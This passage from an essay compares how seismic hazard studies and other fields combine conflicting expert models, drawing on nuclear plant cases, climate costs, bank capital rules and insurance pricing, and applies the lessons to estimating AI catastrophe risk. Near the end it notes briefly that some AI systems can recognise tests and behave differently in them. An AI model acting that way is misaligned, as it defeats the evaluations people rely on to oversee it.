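| 0 (C excluded) | 1 | 10 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 2% | 1 | 10 | 24.4 | 1,000 |
| 4% | 1 | 10 | 44.2 | 1,000 |
| 6% | 1 | 1,000 | 64.0 | 1,000 |

C has 4% of the weight but supplies about 90% of the mean, which is more than four times the 95th percentile. C does not affect the percentile until its weight passes 5%, when the percentile jumps a hundredfold, as value at risk did in the earlier examples.

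This happened around 1990, when the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory assessed the same US plants. The engineer Allin Cornell compared the results and found that the medians were broadly similar, but Livermore's wider spread of opinion produced significantly higher means, as recounted in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026).

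Aldama-Bustos and Douglas also compared thirty studies of individual sites, nearly all of them nuclear. At a given frequency, the mean level of shaking was typically about 1.2 times the median. Because frequency falls steeply as shaking gets stronger, this corresponds to a mean frequency roughly 1.3 to 1.9 times the median. In a few studies the ratio for shaking was two or three times higher than usual, and they attribute this to outlying branches. The mean also tends to rise relative to the other branches as the shaking gets rarer. It can be close to the median for shaking expected every few hundred years and near the 84th percentile for much rarer shaking, so the alarming branches raise the mean most for the events that matter most for safety.

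### The SSHAC procedure

The two sets of studies led US officials and the industry to set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, published the committee's procedure in 1997 and its latest guidance in 2018. There are four levels of study. A Level 3 study, common for nuclear plants, works like this:

1. A small team of specialists collects the data, models and methods that the wider field has proposed, and holds a workshop to find gaps.
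2. At a second workshop, supporters of rival models defend them against challenges.
3. The team builds a logic tree and gives written reasons for its weights and for leaving out any proposed model.
4. At a third workshop, the team sees which branches affect the hazard most and hears criticism from a peer review panel.
5. The panel, which has followed the project from the start, confirms in a letter that the team considered the relevant views and justified its choices.

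The SSHAC team has to learn the rival models, test them through debate and represent what the evidence supports, whatever its members believed at the start. The surveys of AI experts, by contrast, collect people's probabilities and pool them.

The aim is to capture the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is its upper and lower limits. In a 2025 decision about a Californian plant, the NRC equated the range with the 5th to 95th percentiles, which would exclude the worst case.

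NRC tells teams to remove models they find indefensible rather than keep them with a small weight for the sake of inclusiveness. In the three-path tree, excluding C instead of giving it a 2% weight lowers the mean from 24.4 to 4.6. NRC also warns against considering too narrow a range of models, because people tend to underestimate their own uncertainty and the published models may not cover every possibility. Jon Ake of the NRC and a co-author point out that leaving out model uncertainty can bias the mean as well as make the spread too narrow.

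NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can show that a team has captured the full range. Confidence has to come from the procedure and the panel's endorsement. Musson and Winter, in *Objective assessment of source models for seismic hazard studies*, object that such reviews may "simply pile up further subjective judgements" and assess form instead of content. They want analysts to check what each source model implies physically.

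Evidence that the procedure changes the results is limited. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas found no clear link between a study's SSHAC level and the amount of uncertainty it reported, although Level 3 studies differed less from one another than studies outside the system. Results from one site suggest that a fuller study can uncover uncertainty that an earlier one missed. At Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste repository, the 84th percentile for slow shaking was about 20% above the median in a preliminary study and about 65% above it after a Level 4 study.

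### Mean or percentile?

In 2005, specialists argued in the journal *Earthquake Spectra* about which figure should determine how strong a plant must be. Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer favoured percentiles over the mean, because a few extreme branches can control the mean for very rare shaking, and because a regulator who chooses a percentile at least states how confident it wants to be.

Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro replied in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* that the mean is always preferable when a decision needs a single figure. They argued that the mean fits modern interpretations of probability, existing safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. If a regulator limits the expected frequency of accidents, for example, the mean is the quantity to compare with the limit. Roger Musson also favored the mean, arguing that using percentiles discards the probabilities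 in the logic tree.

An older argument for the mean, made in *Treatment of Uncertainty* by a US National Research Council panel that reviewed the SSHAC procedure, is that percentiles depend on a partly arbitrary division of uncertainty between chance and ignorance. Suppose a simple model assumes earthquakes strike at random across a region and predicts 100 cases of strong shaking per million years at a site. A more detailed model gives a 10% chance of an undiscovered fault beneath the site, which would cause 1,000 cases, and a 90% chance of no fault and no strong shaking. The mean is 100 in both models. But when the analyst switches to the detailed model, the median falls from 100 to 0 and the 95th percentile rises from 100 to 1,000, although nobody has learned anything about the ground.

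Marzocchi and colleagues defend percentiles with an example about coins. Tim has two coins, with a 30% and a 40% chance of heads. Tom has three, two with a 70% chance and one with 80%. If someone randomly picks Tim or Tom, then one of his coins, before every toss, 54% of tosses will come up heads in the long run. If the same unknown coin is used throughout, the long-run figure will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, not 54%. A nuclear site is like the single unknown coin, because only one set of faults lies beneath it. Comparing only the mean with earthquake records can therefore lead scientists to reject a sound set of models.

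For a bet on the next toss, 54% is the right figure in both cases. But the chance of ten tails in a row is 0.04% if the coin changes each time and 0.86% if it stays the same, about 20 times higher. A regulator that cares about one plant in one year can therefore use the mean, but the mean alone will understate the chance of repeated failures that share a cause.

The National Academies panel also identified a case where a decision-maker should be more cautious than the mean hazard implies. A plant's owner should decide by the mean if new research is unlikely to change it during the plant's lifetime. Otherwise, the owner has a reason to build in extra strength, because strengthening a finished plant is very expensive and learning that it is stronger than necessary saves little. The panel suggested giving decision-makers each expert's own mean hazard alongside the overall mean. For the two AI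 forecasts used earlier, this would mean publishing 0.1% and 25% next to the average.

US nuclear regulators have largely settled on the mean for design. The NRC's *NUREG-2117* explains that a federal rule requires an appropriate analysis of the uncertainty in a plant's design earthquake, and Regulatory Guide 1.208 derives the design shaking from mean hazard curves. The SSHAC guidance in *NUREG-2117* is not legally binding, and following it doesn't guarantee that the NRC will accept the result.

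### A disputed fault in California

The estimated earthquake risk at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant depends heavily on which models reviewers accept. In 2018 the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, estimated the frequency of earthquake damage to a reactor core there at 3 in 100,000 per year. Three campaign groups petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2024 to close the plant, arguing that the figure should be 140 in 100,000, about 47 times higher.

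The petitioners inferred that thrust faults, where one block of rock rides up over another, slip by up to 2.8 millimetres a year beneath the nearby hills. At that rate, a fault takes about 715 years to build up 2 metres of slip, the average in a 2024 earthquake in Japan. The petitioners assumed that every such earthquake would damage the core.

The NRC's *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (2025) rejected this figure as "not credible" and denied the petition. Surveys had found no sign of the 70 to 100 km fault the figure seemed to require, and the hills were rising by only 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres a year. The petitioners answered that several smaller faults could supply the same total slip. Their expert had presented his views at a SSHAC workshop in 2012, and PG&E's team included parts of them in one of its three models of the local faults. The team had also added 18 imaginary faults to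 allow for undiscovered ones.

If the NRC had treated the petitioners' figure as another branch, a weight of 2.2% would have doubled PG&E's estimate. A weight of 5.1% would have raised it to 1 in 10,000 per year, a benchmark the NRC uses for core damage from all causes. Under a worst-case rule, the NRC would still have had to decide whether the figure belonged in the model set. The NRC based its actual decision on geological evidence that outsiders could read and dispute, whereas a developer's unexplained verbal grade gives them no such evidence.

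Newer measurements have tested some of the weights in PG&E's tree. The main threat to the plant is the offshore Hosgri fault. PG&E's 2015 tree gave the fault a mean slip rate of 1.68 millimetres a year, and the 2023 update raised this to 2.07, according to a letter from the state's Independent Peer Review Panel (2026). Seitz, Johnson and colleagues (2024), writing for the panel, argued that several studies of one undersea slope now give high confidence in a rate of 2.6. They argued that this rate should get 100% of the weight because the other sites don't represent current movement.

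If the frequency of large earthquakes rises in proportion to the slip rate, the update adds 23% to the fault's contribution, and a rate of 2.6 would add 55%. The old weights on the faster rates were therefore too low, but by much less than the petitioners alleged for the thrust faults. Correcting them has been slow. CPUC's *Diablo Canyon Independent Peer Review Panel (IPRP)* records that PG&E answered the panel's 2024 review in January 2025. In February 2026 the panel was still asking what the higher rate meant for the plant's safety.

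### The tsunami at Fukushima

The 2011 tsunami was a much harsher test. Five years earlier, in *Probabilistic tsunami hazard analysis based on logic-tree approach*, Annaka, Satake and colleagues had built logic trees for Japanese tsunamis, using a questionnaire to tsunami and earthquake experts to weight rival hypotheses. One of the researchers worked for Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Company engineers also acknowledged, in *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan*, that a tsunami could exceed the height a plant was designed for.

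In 2008, TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at its Fukushima Daiichi plant, using an earthquake source that a government committee had considered possible since 2002. The plant's defences were designed for about 6 metres. TEPCO asked for more study and had not raised the defences when a tsunami of about 14 to 15 metres struck in March 2011.

One disaster cannot prove that a weight was wrong, because rare events sometimes happen, but it can change the weights a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a tsunami occurs on average every 1,000 years under one branch and every 100,000 years under another, and that the first branch had a weight of 10%. The tsunami is about 100 times as likely under the first branch, so seeing one raises that branch's weight to about 92%. Before the event, the mean would already have been about 1 in 9,200 per year, or 11 times the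 second branch's figure. Both the mean and the worst case would have given TEPCO a clear warning, but the warning would have helped only if TEPCO had acted on it.

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority later repeated the calculation for a point off the Fukushima coast, as if on the day before the disaster. Its newer source model gave a higher frequency for a tsunami of the size that occurred than the conventional model did. But the authority was founded in 2012, after the disaster, so its analysts knew what had happened. This makes the exercise weaker evidence for the newer model than a forecast would have been.

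### Climate policy and bank capital

The *social cost of carbon* is the estimated monetary harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. A US government working group calculated it in 2010 by giving equal weight to three economic models. At a discount rate of 3%, the models gave about $28, $30 and $6, so the average was about $21, a figure that none of them produced. The group also published a 95th percentile of $65 to represent the risk of unusually severe damage.

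In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency again averaged three estimates of damage. This time the estimates were close, ranging from $190 to $200 at a 2% discount rate. Changing the discount rate made a much larger difference, with results from $120 to $340, and the agency reported those results separately instead of averaging them. Analysts can therefore average the estimates in one dispute and leave another dispute open in the same document. In 2025, the Trump administration disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates.

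The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports some extreme possibilities outside its main ranges. Its 2021 report gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions, but said a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out because scientists don't understand well enough how ice sheets collapse. A coastal planner can use the likely range for a car park and the higher figure for a nuclear plant, which would be impossible with only an average. By reporting the higher figure separately, the panel also avoids assigning a probability to the kind of extreme outcome that dominates Weitzman's calculation.

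Bank supervisors combine averages with stress scenarios. Much of the theory of robust risk measures grew out of their need to decide how much capital a bank should hold when its model may be wrong. The international Basel rules for market risk use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, calibrated to a period of financial stress. Banks must calculate it in two ways. One allows losses in some markets to offset gains in others, and the other adds up the losses in each market as if they all happened at once. The rules then take the plain average of the two results, which in effect gives the two calculations a fifty-fifty prior. For example, results of 60 and 100 give a figure of 80.

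When a risk has too little market data, the rules instead require the bank to hold capital against a stress scenario at least as severe as the expected-shortfall calculation. Supervisors also test banks against scenarios such as a deep recession, without estimating how likely those scenarios are. AI catastrophe is much more like these data-poor risks than like share prices, so bank regulation gives little support for relying on an average alone.

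### What insurers charge for disagreement

Experiments show that many insurance professionals do not treat conflicting estimates as equivalent to their mean. For *Ambiguity and Underwriter Decision Processes* (1995), Howard Kunreuther and colleagues sent questionnaires to 896 underwriters, who decide the terms for insuring a risk, and 171 replied. Respondents set premiums for earthquake cover. In some versions of the questionnaire, experts agreed on the probability of a loss, and in others they disagreed widely around the same best estimate.

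| What the underwriters were told | Average premium, compared with full agreement |
|---|---|
| Experts disagree about the probability | 19% to 38% higher |
| Experts disagree about the probability, and the size of the loss is uncertain | 43% to 77% higher |

The exact percentages are not reliable, because each range covers several combinations of probability and loss, and some of the averages come from fewer than ten underwriters. But the direction was the same in every combination.

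*Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (Cabantous, 2007) surveyed 78 French actuaries on how they price a risk when experts agree on a range for its probability, and when experts give precise but conflicting figures. The actuaries charged more in both cases than for a known probability, and charged the most when experts conflicted. *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Kunreuther and colleagues, 2011) repeated the comparison with US insurers. The insurers again tended to charge more for conflict than for a range when covering floods and hurricanes, but they charged less for conflict when covering house fires.

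These are answers to hypothetical questions, and they could reflect a dislike of ambiguity more than good judgement. But an insurer has a sound reason to care about disagreement between experts even if it doesn't mind ambiguity itself. Suppose it covers 10,000 homes, and claims are independent once the true probability is known. If that probability is 1%, the insurer can expect about 100 claims, usually within 20 either way. If instead one expert says 0.5% and another says 1.5%, and they are equally likely to be right, it should prepare for about 50 claims or about 150. The mean is 100 in both cases, but an insurer with enough money for only 120 claims can usually pay them all in the first case and has an even chance of ruin in the second.

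An agreed range of 0.5% to 1.5% falls in between, because the true figure may well be near the middle. This could explain part of the extra charge for conflict, though not why house fires were different. An analyst who reported only "1%" in all three situations would leave out the information the insurer needs to decide how much capital to hold.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Seismologists can use physics to constrain the weights they give to different models. Satellite measurements and old shorelines show how fast rock builds up strain, and a fault's length limits the size of the earthquake it can produce. The NRC used both kinds of argument against the petitioners at Diablo Canyon. AI developers have no comparable theory of their systems. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that training fits billions or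 trillions of internal values to data, so developers lack a blueprint from which to predict behaviour.

A few decades of small earthquakes also help to estimate the frequency of large ones that nobody alive has seen, because in most regions earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude. Nobody has established a similar rule connecting minor AI incidents to catastrophes. With so little evidence, the initial weights matter far more than in most sciences. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) makes this point about existential hazards in general.

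AI systems also change much faster than faults. PG&E's SSHAC study ran from June 2011 to March 2015, which was acceptable because faults hardly change in four years. An AI study of that length would describe systems that people had stopped using. Unlike faults, some AI systems can also recognise tests and act differently in them.

Independent nuclear regulators have long been able to demand a plant's whole logic tree and refuse it a licence. Most countries have no comparable regulator for AI developers, and the EU has only recently begun to use such powers. Without such a regulator, an AI developer could use a logic tree and still choose the branches, the weights and the reviewers itself.

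Nuclear safety doesn't rely on the mean alone either. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements that apply however unlikely an accident seems. A reactor needs a containment building even if its mean hazard is low, so the public has some protection from an earthquake even if a mistaken weight in the logic tree makes the hazard estimate too low. Touzet and colleagues recommend the same combination for AI, but developers cannot yet give equally firm guarantees, because nobody can inspect a trained system's workings well enough to prove what it will not do.
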